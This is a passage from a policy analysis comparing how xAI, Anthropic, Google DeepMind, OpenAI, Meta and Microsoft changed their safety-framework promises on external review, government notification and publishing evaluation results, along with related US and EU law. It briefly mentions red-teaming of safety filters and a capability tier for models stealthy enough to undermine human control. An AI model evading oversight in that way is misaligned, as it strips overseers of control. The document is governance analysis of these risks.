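Two days after publishing the August version, xAI replaced the file without changing the date on it. According to Zhu, the only change in wording was the removal of "AISI", presumably Britain's AI Security Institute, from the list of organisations that helped choose the blocked topics. The remaining names were SecureBio, the US standards agency NIST, the think tank RAND and EBRC, a consortium of engineering biologists. Zhu does not count this as a material change, since the sentence describes past work and contains no commitment. xAI may have been correcting a mistake, but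 it gave no explanation, and anyone who downloaded the framework on the first day has a copy that still lists AISI as having helped.

In December, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) replaced this document. It listed the best practices of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, among xAI's reference standards, and gave red-teaming protocols as the example. The equivalent passage in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), published in June, mentions only NIST's risk management framework and an international standard for AI management systems. Referring to a protocol is much weaker than promising to hire outside testers, but it did give readers a standard to compare xAI's red-teaming against.

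xAI has never published an account of what it changed. By Zhu's count, its four revisions contain 88 material changes, and readers can find them only by comparing the texts themselves.

### Anthropic's experts, compliance reviews and security audits

In its first RSP, in September 2023, Anthropic promised not to deploy models that needed its third level of safeguards if adversarial testing by world-class red-teamers showed a meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse. The policy set a high standard for the testers' skill but did not require them to be independent of the company.

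In version 2.0 (October 2024), Anthropic made two broader promises, which remained in version 2.2. It would seek input from external experts while developing and carrying out its capability and safeguard assessments, and it "may" also consult them before making a final decision. An expert could therefore help design a test without seeing what Anthropic concluded from it.

Anthropic's other promise was to commission a third party, roughly once a year, to review whether it had followed the policy's main procedures, though not whether its decisions were right. This is the only clear promise of an outside compliance audit in the texts compared here. It would have made an outsider responsible for finding the kinds of lapses that Anthropic had just reported about itself.

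Under version 2.2's standard for the third level of safeguards, Anthropic was also to develop plans to audit its security programme and share the findings with management. It expected these audits to include independent checks of its risk assessments, sampling to see whether security controls worked, and regular tests by well-known expert red-teamers.

Anthropic had by then narrowed what such an audit would need to establish, without needing to change the passage on audits. In May 2025 it changed a footnote so that the security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Previously the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised.

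Version 3.0, published in February 2026, omits the passage. Zhu first coded it as removed, then found a counterpart in the compliance document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic states there that it regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed, and it mentions penetration testing and third-party risk assessments. Zhu therefore classifies the promise as relocated. Anthropic explained version 3.0 at length but did not tell readers where the audit promise had moved.

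Neither passage is clearly stronger. The old one used weak wording ("develop plans", "we expect"), and the new one states more firmly that independent reviews take place regularly. But the old passage said much more about what an audit would involve. An outsider who knew that Anthropic had carried out one penetration test and one outside review could not easily tell whether it had met the new version.

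Outsiders also cannot confirm from the texts now available that the promise was in force throughout. The statement comes from a July 2026 version of the compliance document, five months after version 3.0 of the RSP, and Anthropic has withdrawn that document's three earlier versions. Its changelog, which Zhu reproduces, records no change to the section on security, so the statement probably dates from the first version in December 2025.

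### How external review of Anthropic's Risk Reports works

Since version 3.0, Anthropic's main provision for outside review has concerned its Risk Reports. The reviewers comment on the reasoning in those reports.

1. Anthropic writes a Risk Report.
2. Something triggers a review, which is mandatory for reports on models that can fully automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and otherwise only an aim.
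3. Anthropic selects the reviewers. When it announced version 3.0, it said that they should know AI safety research well, have reason to be candid, and be free of major conflicts of interest.
4. The reviewers receive the report with few or no redactions, so they can see evidence that the public cannot.
5. They publish a review of Anthropic's analysis and decisions. Anthropic still makes the decisions.

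This goes further than OpenAI's clause on expert opinion because, once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic must have a review done and the result is public. A reviewer who had seen the evidence and thought it did not support Anthropic's conclusion could say so openly.

Even a good review of a Risk Report leaves a lot unchecked. Reviewers who read that a model failed a set of biology tests can ask whether the tests were hard enough, but they have not run the tests themselves. They might also find the reasoning sound without learning that Anthropic had missed a deadline or skipped an approval. A compliance audit of the kind promised in version 2.2 would look for such lapses.

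Letting a company choose its own reviewers is an obvious weakness. In April 2026, version 3.2 partly addressed this by giving new powers to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), an independent body that elects some of the company's directors and whose members have no financial stake in it. The LTBT can now request an external review of a Risk Report and has the power to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the LTBT regularly.

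Under the amendment, a review may happen even if no model has crossed the threshold and Anthropic would rather not have one. The LTBT can also stop Anthropic from appointing a friendly reviewer. But Anthropic's summary says the LTBT may "request" a review, which is a weaker word than "require", and Anthropic still chooses which reviewers to propose. How much the amendment achieves will depend on how willing the trustees are to reject Anthropic's candidates.

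Changes elsewhere in the RSP can also affect external review. In version 3.1, also from April 2026, Anthropic clarified its threshold for AI research. Some readers had taken "doubling the rate of progress" to mean doubling researchers' productivity, and Anthropic explained that it meant progress in AI capabilities overall. It said this did not significantly change the policy. But mandatory review depends on how much a model speeds up AI research, so the definition helps determine when outsiders get to see a report.

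The same version changed which internal models a Risk Report has to cover and how Anthropic uses feedback from its own staff on the reports. Zhu found both changes in Anthropic's published markup, but Anthropic did not say whether the changes made the policy stricter or looser.

In May, version 3.3 changed how Anthropic updates its assessment of individual models between Risk Reports. In July, version 3.4 again revised the threshold for automated AI research, according to the compliance document's changelog. Depending on the new wording, that revision may have made review mandatory earlier or later than before.

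### Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft

Google DeepMind has promised less than OpenAI originally did, so it has had less to withdraw. In version 1.0 of its framework, it said it would explore how to involve independent third parties in assessing and reducing risks. In version 2.0, it said it "may" use external evaluators if it needed their expertise to judge how close a model was to a threshold. This was more specific but left the decision with the company.

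Version 3.0 loosened two related provisions. DeepMind had said it would update its safety cases, the arguments for why a model is safe enough to deploy, through red-teaming. As Zhu records, it now says safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". The old wording gave the company a regular occasion to bring in outside red-teamers, though it did not require any. DeepMind also replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". That would make a compliance audit harder, because an auditor can ask a named council for its minutes but would first have to establish what counts as an appropriate function.

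Meta's 2025 framework provides for workshops with experts, some from outside the company, to identify new threats. These experts advise Meta on what to test for but do not check the results. Meta now needs evidence before it deploys a "high"-risk model, but the rule does not require it to use outside red-teamers, who would be an obvious source of that evidence.

Microsoft said in its 2025 framework that it would involve qualified external experts in evaluations "as appropriate". It also made the framework subject to internal audit, the closest thing to a compliance audit at any of these three developers. Internal auditors are independent of the teams that build the models and can see records that outsiders would struggle to obtain. But they report to Microsoft, and the public has no way of knowing what they find.

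### Promises lost, kept and gained

| Type of review | Lost or weakened | Kept or moved | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the model | OpenAI: access for researchers and governments became third-party evaluation at its discretion. xAI: it "may", no longer "will", let vetted users such as auditors get answers to dangerous requests. | None identified | Google DeepMind: the option of using external evaluators (version 2.0) |
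| Testing the safeguards | xAI: testing continues without the promise of external red teams. | Anthropic: security audits moved to its compliance document, in less detail. | OpenAI: third-party security audits for High models; outside stress tests of safeguards, at its discretion |
| Commenting on the reasoning | OpenAI: audits of Scorecard evaluations gave way to expert opinion that its Safety Advisory Group may seek. | xAI: it may still give red teams and governments unredacted documents. | Anthropic: public external review of Risk Reports, mandatory above a threshold; the LTBT can request reviews and approve reviewers |
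| Auditing compliance | None identified | None identified | Anthropic: a roughly annual third-party review of procedures (added in version 2.0) |

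## Informing governments: what the texts say

A promise to tell a government about a dangerous model has five parts: what event triggers it, who decides that the event has happened, which authority the company will tell, what it will say, and by when. An invented promise with all five might read:

- We will tell the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation within 72 hours if a model scores above 60% on our virology test, and will hand over the full results.

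The Center, known as CAISI, is a US government body that tests AI models. Anyone who later saw the score and its date could tell whether the company had kept its promise.

A company can weaken any of these parts while keeping the word "will". If it changes the trigger to "a serious risk", it has to decide what is serious. If it removes the deadline, it can wait until after the launch. If the promise names no agency, calling one friendly official may be enough to fulfill it.

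These promises are also harder for outsiders to check than promises to publish, because anyone can see that a report is missing, but only the company and the government know whether they spoke privately.

### Google DeepMind: from exploring to aiming

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) contains no promise to inform governments. Under "Future work", the company said it was "exploring internal policies" on alerting "relevant stakeholder bodies" when, for example, a model met its evaluation thresholds. In some cases it might also tell them how it planned to reduce the risk and how well its measures had worked.

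This did not commit the company to anything, since it could explore a policy and then reject it. But the idea was ambitious because the evaluation thresholds were part of the company's early-warning tests, so outsiders would have heard early.

The first real commitment came nine months later, in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025). It applies when the company assesses that a model has reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL, its name for a capability threshold) that poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". The company will then "aim to share information with appropriate government authorities" where this will help the development of safe AI.

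Almost every phrase narrows the promise:

- "If we assess" makes the company the judge. A government that thought a model dangerous could not invoke the clause.
- The model must have reached a CCL. Setting off an early-warning test is no longer enough.
- The risk must be "unmitigated", so the clause does not apply if the company believes its safeguards work.
- The risk must also be "material" and concern "overall public safety", which leaves out lesser dangers.
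- "Aim to" commits the company only to trying.
- "Appropriate" authorities could be in any country, and the company chooses them.
- Sharing must help to make AI safe, which is again for the company to judge.

If all these conditions are met, the information "may include" the model's relevant characteristics, evaluation results and mitigation plans. This is subject to confidentiality and to "considerations around proprietary and sensitive information", and the clause has no deadline.

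The word "unmitigated" probably matters most. Under the rest of version 2.0, the company puts a model that has reached a misuse CCL on general release only after an internal body finds its safety case adequate. If the company follows that process, the model should not pose an unmitigated risk at release. The clause would therefore mainly apply to a model still inside the company, a stolen model, or one whose safeguards failed after launch. It would be useful for warning governments of emergencies, but it would not give them routine notice of what new models can do.

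Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) changed the clause slightly. Google now aims to share "relevant information", which gives it a little more room to leave things out. The sharing must now help the "safety of frontier AI" instead of the development of safe AI. This may be a small improvement, since warning the police about a stolen model would not help anyone develop safe AI but could make frontier AI safer. Google also added that it "may engage" outsiders, including governments, to inform its practices, which allows it to ask governments for advice but does not commit it to telling them anything.

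Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) keeps the clause unchanged except for one American spelling. The clause's scope depends on the list of CCLs, however, and that list has changed. Version 3.0 had already widened the scope by adding a CCL for harmful manipulation, and narrowed it by dropping one for automated cyberattacks on poorly defended organisations.

Version 3.1 introduced a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), for risks that are significant but not severe. One TCL covers models that are stealthy and understand their situation well enough that Google cannot rule out their seriously undermining human control. Version 3.0 defined a Critical Capability Level (CCL) in almost identical terms. The disclosure clause mentions only CCLs, so it no longer applies to a model at this TCL, even if the risk is unmitigated.

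The practical loss may be small, because Google had called its misalignment CCLs illustrative and might never have applied the clause to them. But a reader who compared only the two disclosure clauses would miss the change. Google's summary of version 3.1 mentions that this risk area was reorganised, but not how that affected disclosure.

Google made no commitment in 2024, made a weak one in 2025, and has roughly kept it since, which is a gain overall. The commitment is narrower than the idea Google was exploring in version 1.0, but Google never promised to carry out that idea, so the difference is not a broken or withdrawn promise.

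Stelling and colleagues gave Google 50% for sharing information with governments and other companies, and criticised "may" and "aim to" as vague. The condition that triggers sharing deserves at least as much criticism. If Google changed only "aim to" to "will", it could still share nothing about any model whose risks it believed it had mitigated.

### Anthropic's notice to the US government

Anthropic once made a much simpler promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Under the heading "U.S. Government notice", the company wrote that it "will notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protections than the ASL-2 Standard. ASL-2 (AI Safety Level 2) was the baseline set of safeguards for all Anthropic's models, including training them to refuse harmful requests and enough security to stop most opportunistic thieves.

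The notice probably dates from version 2.0, in October 2024, because according to Anthropic's changelog, versions 2.1 and 2.2 changed only capability thresholds, the safeguards attached to them, and the scope of a security standard.

After full testing, Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below its capability thresholds. If it could not, it had to treat the model as having crossed one and apply stronger safeguards. The need for stronger safeguards triggered the notice to the government, so the government would hear about doubtful cases as well as clear ones, even when a model's safeguards were excellent.

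The other parts of the promise were weak. Anthropic did not say which agency it would notify, what it would tell the agency, or when, so a one-line email after the launch would have met the terms.

In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that it expected it would "likely" share evaluation details with a US government entity for models it trained or used in a limited way without releasing them publicly. These details would take the place of the summaries it published for released models. This would have given the government more information than the main promise did, but the wording was much weaker.

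Neither passage is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The promise to notify the government was one of four in the old section on transparency and external input, and it is the only one without a recognisable successor. Risk Reports replaced the published summaries, and Anthropic says it will "usually" seek feedback on them from outside experts. The promise of a roughly annual third-party compliance review remains almost word for word.

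Anthropic dropped the promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and has not restored it. The promise is missing from the current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), and none of the changelog entries for the versions in between mentions it.

In the current text, the closest thing to a promise to notify governments is Anthropic's commitment to share its analysis with policymakers once a model could replace the scarce experts needed for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic could do that without saying which of its models had crossed the threshold.

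Version 3.3 changed the trigger for this commitment. Under version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help threat actors cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. The current definition is broader in that it covers weapons that could do damage comparable to the pandemic's. But it also requires the model to substitute for rare expertise, which may be harder to meet than "significantly help".

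Anthropic weakened another promise involving the US government. Version 2.2 allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones. In that case, Anthropic would "invest significantly in making a case to the U.S. government" for regulation. The current text requires Anthropic's Risk Report to describe what the company did to encourage regulation if it considers the industry's risks high and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to other developers. Anthropic no longer promises that these efforts will be significant.

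For unreleased models, it is less clear that the change was a loss. Anthropic now promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally could pose risks, from misalignment or automated research, that significantly exceed those it has already analysed in public. Officials can read that analysis, and there is now a deadline. But under the old footnote they could have received details that Anthropic would not publish, and Anthropic does not promise them an unredacted version in the current text.

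| Part | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | Google, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model needs more than baseline safeguards | A model could replace scarce experts in developing novel chemical or biological weapons | A model at a CCL poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety |
| Who decides | Anthropic | Anthropic | Google |
| Who hears | A "relevant" US government entity | Policymakers | "Appropriate" government authorities |
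| What they hear | Not specified | Threat pathways and policy recommendations | "Relevant information", with three examples |
| Deadline | None | None | None |
| Verb | "Will" | "Will" | "Aim to" |

Anthropic's changelog in version 3.0 does not mention the dropped promise to notify the government. It calls the update "a comprehensive rewrite" and refers readers to the announcement for a summary. Anthropic's page of past versions describes the update the same way. That page links to marked-up comparisons for version 2.2 and for versions 3.1 to 3.3, but not for 3.0. A comparison of two such different documents would have been hard to read, though it would have shown the deleted sentence. GovAI's detailed review of the changes in version 3.0 does not mention the dropped promise either.

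Anthropic had a reasonable case for changing the trigger. By February 2026 it already had ASL-3 protections in place and was promising to maintain them, so the old notice would have applied to one leading model after another. It had also stopped defining future safeguards by ASL number. But it could have tied a new notice to one of the thresholds in version 3.0.

### OpenAI and xAI

The provisions on outside involvement in version 2 of OpenAI's framework include no clear equivalent to Anthropic's former commitment to notify the government. Section 5.2, which replaced the Beta's promise of "government access", does not require OpenAI to tell any government that a model has crossed a threshold.

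xAI's August 2025 statement that it "may" give government agencies unredacted documents is specific about what officials might receive, but xAI did not tie it to any particular event.

### The White House commitments

In the White House commitments of July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all promised to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments", as quoted in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The information to be shared concerned trust and safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to get around safeguards.

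The commitment covered a wide range of subjects, and an attempt to get around safeguards could matter even if the model had crossed no threshold. But it had no trigger, named no authority and set no deadline. "Work toward" is also about as weak as "aim to". A company that occasionally met officials could plausibly say it was working toward sharing information.

In early 2025 Anthropic removed the White House commitments from its website. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks changes to AI companies' policies, noticed the deletion. According to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025), Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark responded that the company still intended to honour its voluntary commitments.

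The RSP partly supports that response. Version 2.2, which took effect about two months after the deletion became news, still cited the White House commitments, described the RSP as helping to satisfy them, and contained the promise to notify the US government. The deletion made the commitments harder to find, but it does not show that Anthropic had abandoned them.

Version 3.0 no longer cites the White House commitments. Anthropic (2026) describes on its Transparency Hub, last updated in July, how it shares information about risks, including its work with CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute on independent testing. Beside that passage, it lists commitments from the G7 and the AI Seoul Summit but not the White House commitments, which it may still regard as binding.

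### When a company judges its safeguards adequate

Suppose a company finds that its new model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known biological weapon. It adds safeguards, its testers fail to get past them, and it releases the model. Must it tell any government, leaving aside statutory reporting and the June 2026 executive order?

- Anthropic, under version 2.2: yes. The model needs more than the baseline safeguards, so Anthropic must notify a US government entity, however good the new safeguards are.
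- Anthropic, under version 3.4: no. It must maintain strong protections and publish updates on them in its Risk Reports, but it does not have to notify anyone in government directly.
- Google, under version 3.1: no. Even if the model has reached a CCL, Google considers the risk mitigated, so the disclosure clause does not apply.
- OpenAI, under section 5.2 of version 2: no. It can invite a government institute to test the model or its safeguards, but it can also decide that this is unnecessary.

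Governments have at least two reasons to want to know about a model's capabilities even when the company believes its safeguards work and could reasonably say there is little to report. The company may have overestimated its safeguards, and officials cannot question a judgment they have not heard about. The next developer to reach the same capability may also have worse safeguards, and early notice would give a health or security agency time to prepare.

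If a more capable model could replace the rare experts needed for a novel weapon, Anthropic's current text requires the company to share its analysis of the threat with policymakers, even if its safeguards are strong. Google's promise would still apply only if Google thought that a serious risk remained.

The answers also change if, a month after the release, users find a reliable way past the safeguards. Google would aim to inform the appropriate authorities if it judged that the resulting risk to public safety was material. Anthropic would have to discuss in its next Risk Report how well its safeguards were working, but these reports come out only every three to six months, and the current RSP does not require it to warn a government sooner.

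## Publishing evaluation results: what the texts say

When a company promises to publish its test results, anyone can see whether a document has appeared, but how useful it is depends on the wording of the promise. Suppose a company announces that its new model scored 43% on a test of virology knowledge. Readers can learn little from that number alone about how dangerous the model is. The testers may have used a version that refuses dangerous questions, or allowed it only one attempt. Expert virologists might score 30% on the same test, or 90%. The company may or may not have decided beforehand what score would worry it.

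A company that promises to publish evaluation results also needs to commit to publishing its method. It needs to state which models the promise covers, how soon the results will appear, and what it may leave out. A report published six months after a launch can still help researchers, but it is too late for a customer deciding whether to use the model.

### OpenAI's Scorecard

In the Beta version of its framework, OpenAI (2023) promised to maintain a Scorecard of its models' risk in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It would rate the risk in each area as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after safeguards. OpenAI said it would update the Scorecard frequently, based on new research, red-teaming and any misuse it observed.

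Readers who saw an entry of "high" before safeguards and "medium" after them would have known that the model was dangerous enough to need safeguards and that OpenAI thought the safeguards worked. They could also have expected OpenAI to change the entry if it discovered serious misuse after release.

However, OpenAI only implied that it would make the Scorecard public. It described the Scorecard as a section of the public framework but did not say it would publish each update. The Scorecard in the Beta was a template with made-up ratings. It is also unclear whether each model would have had its own Scorecard. A single one for the whole company might have shown only the highest risk in each area.

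### OpenAI's results for "major deployments"

Version 2 has no Scorecard. Instead, OpenAI promises in section 5.2 to release information about its results "for major deployments". This will include the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations in each tracked area, and its reasons for deploying the model. If the model is above the High threshold, OpenAI will also describe the safeguards.

This promise to publish is clearer than the Beta's and covers more of the reasoning. The Scorecard might have shown a "medium" rating without the reasons for it.

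The new promise applies to fewer occasions, though, and OpenAI does not define "major". The promise does not use "covered deployment", OpenAI's term for the deployments it has to assess, so readers cannot use the examples OpenAI gives of such deployments to work out when to expect a report. OpenAI can therefore test a model under the framework and publish nothing.

OpenAI also no longer promises to keep a published rating up to date. It says it will reassess its evaluations as testing techniques improve, but does not promise to publish the results. If OpenAI later concluded that a model was more dangerous than it first appeared, the public might still have only the original report.

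Readers also get less detail about models below the High threshold. OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" ratings because, according to its change log, they "were not operationally involved" in its work. That is reasonable from the company's point of view, since its main safeguards depend on the High and Critical thresholds. But outsiders no longer get an early warning from seeing a model's rating rise from low to medium.

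OpenAI had a better reason for dropping its ratings of models with safeguards in place. It produced those ratings by rerunning its capability tests on the protected model, an approach it now calls "flawed". A low score from a model that refuses to answer does not show that an attacker couldn't get past the refusals. A description of the safeguards could be more informative than a second rating, although OpenAI does not specifically promise to publish how well the safeguards performed.

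OpenAI's automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores it chooses in advance as a sign that a model may have reached a dangerous level. Section 5.2 does not include these thresholds among the things OpenAI will publish. Readers may therefore see a result like the 43% in the virology example without learning what score would have worried the company.

Someone who wants to know the risk level of a particular OpenAI model now has to look for the report from its release, which may not exist if OpenAI did not consider the release major.

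Version 2 adds a promise that applies if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards. OpenAI may then relax its own requirements, but it must publicly acknowledge the change and meet certain other conditions.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

In version 2.0 of its RSP, Anthropic introduced Capability Reports, Safeguards Reports and a public page for overviews of past reports. In a Capability Report, Anthropic argues that a model is far enough below the capability thresholds. In a Safeguards Report, it argues that the model's protections are good enough.

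The table compares what Anthropic had promised to publish by version 2.2 with what it has promised to publish since version 3.0.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Since version 3.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Summaries of Capability and Safeguards Reports when Anthropic deploys a model | Risk Reports every three to six months, and separate analyses of much more capable models | Broader, but no longer tied to each release |
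| Model cards | For significant new models | Mentioned as "system cards", but not promised | Removed from the RSP |
| Warning signs | Where possible, the test results that would show a model had outgrown the baseline safeguards | No similar promise | Removed |
| Future plans | Plans for tests and safeguards, with updates expected at least every 6 to 12 months | A Frontier Safety Roadmap with public goals | Strengthened |
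| Noncompliance | Periodic information about internal reports of possible breaches | Anthropic "may" give public notice of confirmed, serious cases | Weakened |

The Risk Reports are the largest addition. The old summaries mainly addressed whether a model needed stronger safeguards and whether it had them. Anthropic promises to describe in each Risk Report how its models could cause a catastrophe, its evidence about each model, and how well its safeguards work. It must then estimate the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. It also promises to say so if it thinks a model poses a significant risk, even when competitors' models are just as dangerous.

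Anthropic must also revisit its earlier reports and discuss any noteworthy changes in how it reduces risk, including temporary lapses. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes the resulting disclosure in August 2026, in which Anthropic reported the gap in its safeguards and downgraded its own verdict from February.

Risk Reports can also cover unreleased models, which a promise limited to released models would not have required. The August report discussed two successors to Claude Mythos 5, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on how it handles unreleased models.

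Anthropic promises a separate risk analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, but it does not publish a Risk Report with each new model. Since version 3.0, it has changed which earlier models count in this comparison. Suppose the latest Risk Report covers model A. Anthropic then releases the much stronger model B, with a risk analysis in its system card, followed by model C, which is slightly better than B. Version 3.0 required a separate analysis of C because C is much stronger than A, but the current text does not, because it also counts the analysis of B. This avoids repetitive reports, but readers interested in C have to rely on the analysis of B until the next Risk Report.

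### Anthropic's Roadmap

The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out what Anthropic plans to do about security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls these plans "public goals" instead of "hard commitments", and publishes the Roadmap with redactions. It promises to report whether it has met each goal and to keep past Roadmaps online. Anthropic also says it will try not to make goals easier simply because it cannot reach them.

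Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives an example of a company setting a public goal and reporting the result. In February, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants combined in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find. The target date was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic announced in October that it had succeeded. The public could check the date and see what counted as success, but Anthropic made the comparison itself.

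A goal like this is much easier to follow than the general plans promised in version 2.2. But Anthropic can miss it without breaking the RSP, as long as it says so.

### What Anthropic no longer promises to publish

In its announcement, Anthropic presented version 3.0 as a way to "increase the transparency and accountability of our decision-making". The Risk Reports and the Roadmap support that description, but two of the dropped promises make it harder for outsiders to check the company's conclusions.

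In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to describe warning signs before running a test, but only "where possible". If a company says in advance what score would be worrying, readers can compare the result with it. A company that chooses the score afterwards may be tempted to choose one that the model has passed. Anthropic now says it cannot give highly specific details in advance about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. That may be an honest account of the science, since good tests go out of date quickly, but it leaves readers more dependent on Anthropic's judgment.

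Anthropic also no longer promises periodic information about possible breaches and other difficulties in carrying out the policy. It now has to update its board every quarter, but it can choose whether to tell the public, even when it has confirmed a breach that involves a material safety risk.

Risk Reports make up for some of this, because Anthropic must discuss noteworthy lapses in its safeguards in them. They might not cover procedural failures, such as the evaluations Anthropic finished three days late in 2024. The roughly annual third-party review should catch such failures, but Anthropic does not promise to publish the findings.

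### Google's disclosure clause

The disclosure section of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains no promise to publish evaluation results. Besides the clause on governments, it says only that Google "may also consider" telling other external organisations so that they can learn from one another and coordinate their response. Google could do this without informing the public.

Google's disclosure clause has covered disclosure to governments since version 2.0, so Google has not withdrawn a promise of public reporting from it. Google can still publish results voluntarily, but stopping would not breach this clause.

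### What companies may withhold

Companies have good reasons to keep some details private. A report explaining exactly which steps of pathogen production a model helps with could help someone make a pathogen. A precise description of a safety filter could show attackers how to avoid it. Companies also want to protect trade secrets, such as their training methods. These reasons usually justify leaving out a passage or a technical detail, but seldom an overall conclusion about risk.

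None of the current clauses limits the company to these reasons. OpenAI can redact or summarise its results "where necessary, such as to protect intellectual property or safety", which gives those two reasons only as examples. The word "necessary" sets some limit, but OpenAI decides what is necessary and does not promise to tell readers when it has removed something.

Under version 2.2, Anthropic could leave out "sensitive details", which it did not define. Since version 3.0, it has listed four grounds for redaction: legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. This is more informative, but Anthropic says its reasons "include but are not limited to" these four. Some of the grounds are also broad. Intellectual property includes "other confidential business information", and legal compliance includes contracts with third parties, which Anthropic can choose not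 to sign.

Version 3.4 added a requirement that Anthropic disclose each redaction in the public version. Anthropic also aims to give a brief reason for each one, though it warns that many of the reasons will be very general. It says its previous Risk Report already met this standard, so the change commits it to an existing practice.

In the same version, Anthropic reduced the number of employees guaranteed to see the full report. Previously, all staff with regular clearance could see it. Now Anthropic promises to share it with at least 200 employees, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some information is too sensitive to share widely in a growing company. The change matters to outsiders because employees who have read the full report can object if the public version is misleading.

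Anthropic has a much stricter rule for redacting the Risk Reports it gives to outside experts for review. It may remove only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights, and it says sensitivity alone is not a sufficient reason. That rule would be too strict for the public version, because only the reviewers have to keep the contents confidential. But Anthropic could still publish a complete list of permitted reasons for redacting the public version, which would rule out hiding a result because it was embarrassing.

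xAI's August 2025 offer of unredacted documents to red teams and government agencies was only a "may", so an agency that wanted to see what xAI had removed had to rely on the company's goodwill.

### A mid-year upgrade

Suppose a company upgrades a model on 10 July. The new version keeps the same name and comes from the same original training run, but further training has made it noticeably better at planning laboratory work. The company tests it and concludes that it is still below every capability threshold. Leaving aside legal duties, what would the public learn?

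Under version 2 of OpenAI's framework, the public might see no evaluation results for an upgrade that brings an unexpectedly significant gain in capability. Version 2 lists such an upgrade as an example of a covered deployment, so OpenAI would run its automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report for its Safety Advisory Group. The public would see results only if OpenAI considered the upgrade a major deployment, and version 2 sets no deadline for publishing them.

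Anthropic would eventually have to publish something about the upgrade, because its Risk Reports cover every publicly available model. If the upgrade were significantly more capable than all the models Anthropic had already analysed publicly, Anthropic would have to publish an analysis when it released the upgrade. Otherwise, it could wait until the next Risk Report.

That wait could be longer than six months. Since version 3.4, each report need only cover the models available on a date up to 30 days before publication. A report published on 20 July could cover Anthropic's models as of 25 June and leave out the upgrade, and the next report might not appear until 20 January. Even then, the upgraded version might not get a separate assessment, because Anthropic may analyse similar models together.

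Google has detailed rules for testing such an upgrade. After further training, Google compares the new version with the last one that had a full assessment, so a series of small improvements should eventually add up to a noticeable change. Google repeats the full assessment if the model has improved materially and the improvement could undermine Google's earlier reasons for accepting the risk. But it does not promise in the framework to publish the results or to say that it ran the tests. The clause on informing governments would not apply either, because the model has not reached a Critical Capability Level.

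## Legal duties that cover the same ground

A developer that drops a promise from its safety framework may still have to do the same thing by law. California and the European Union already impose duties on the largest developers, and New York will from January 2027. These laws replace some of the dropped promises and require more than others did, but much of the required information goes to a regulator and never reaches the public.

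### Who has to comply

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of its duties fall on companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The law concerns catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

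California's law does not cover a model trained with less computing power than its threshold, even if the model is dangerous and as capable as those the law covers. The state's Department of Technology must advise every year, starting by January 2027, on whether to update the definition of covered models.

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers one way to comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part, with a statement from the experts who led the drafting. They assumed that only 5 to 15 companies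 would be subject to the chapter.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the governor thought the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The final version, signed in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports, so most of what follows about California's public reports will soon apply in New York too.

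### Testing fine-tuned and derivative models

California's SB 53 lets developers choose their own tests. They must publish how they decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities, but they don't have to fine-tune the model for misuse before testing it. The law therefore does not replace OpenAI's old promise to test versions of its models trained for a particular kind of misuse.

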